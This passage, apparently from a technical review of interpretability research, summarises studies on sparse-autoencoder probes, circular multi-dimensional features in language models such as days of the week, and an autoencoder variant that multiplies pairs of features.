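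Autoencoder units might still make good inputs for a probe, since a few interpretable units could be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activation values. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then added probes that used 16 or 128 autoencoder units to the set of methods.

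With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes were selected in validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. The probes also gave no average gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers had expected them to help. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. On two such tasks, removing units that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05, so irrelevant units explain part of the problem.

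Kantamneni and colleagues didn't examine logical combinations separately, but their results make autoencoders a poor first choice for replacing a failed probe when labels are available. Autoencoder units may be more useful as clues to which features a probe fails to distinguish.

### Features with several dimensions

Some features take more than two values and need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A place's position can be split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent, but a position on a circle can't be split in either way. The researchers found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in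 circles. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles to calculate, for example, which day comes four days after Monday.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, a linear probe on the circle's plane can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest. It can therefore read "Saturday or Sunday" but not "Monday or Thursday". In total it can separate 44 of the 128 possible sets of days, which is the number given by Cover's formula for seven points in a plane. It can read "Monday" alone, but with a margin of only 0.19 for a circle of radius 1. The simple remedy is to read both coordinates of the plane and calculate the angle.

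Engels and colleagues point out that such a circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. But a sparse autoencoder may describe it badly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows in a toy model that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its loss by using many units to cover a circle, each covering a short arc. This may leave fewer units for rare features.

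Another proposal is to build products of features into the autoencoder itself. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) added a component that multiplies pairs of features. With 50,000 features there are 1.25 billion pairs, so the component gives each feature 300 numbers, 15 million in total, and computes the products' weights from them. The trained system had 41 per cent lower reconstruction error than an ordinary autoencoder. Claflin also adjusted one of the component's features and reported an interaction between formality and emotion in the model's word choices, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.027).

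Most of the improvement appears to come from the ordinary linear part of the added component rather than from the products. In an earlier version, which Claflin trained on the errors of a finished autoencoder, the linear part accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction and the products for 4.5 per cent. The experiments covered only one layer of one model with three billion parameters, so products might matter more in other layers or models.
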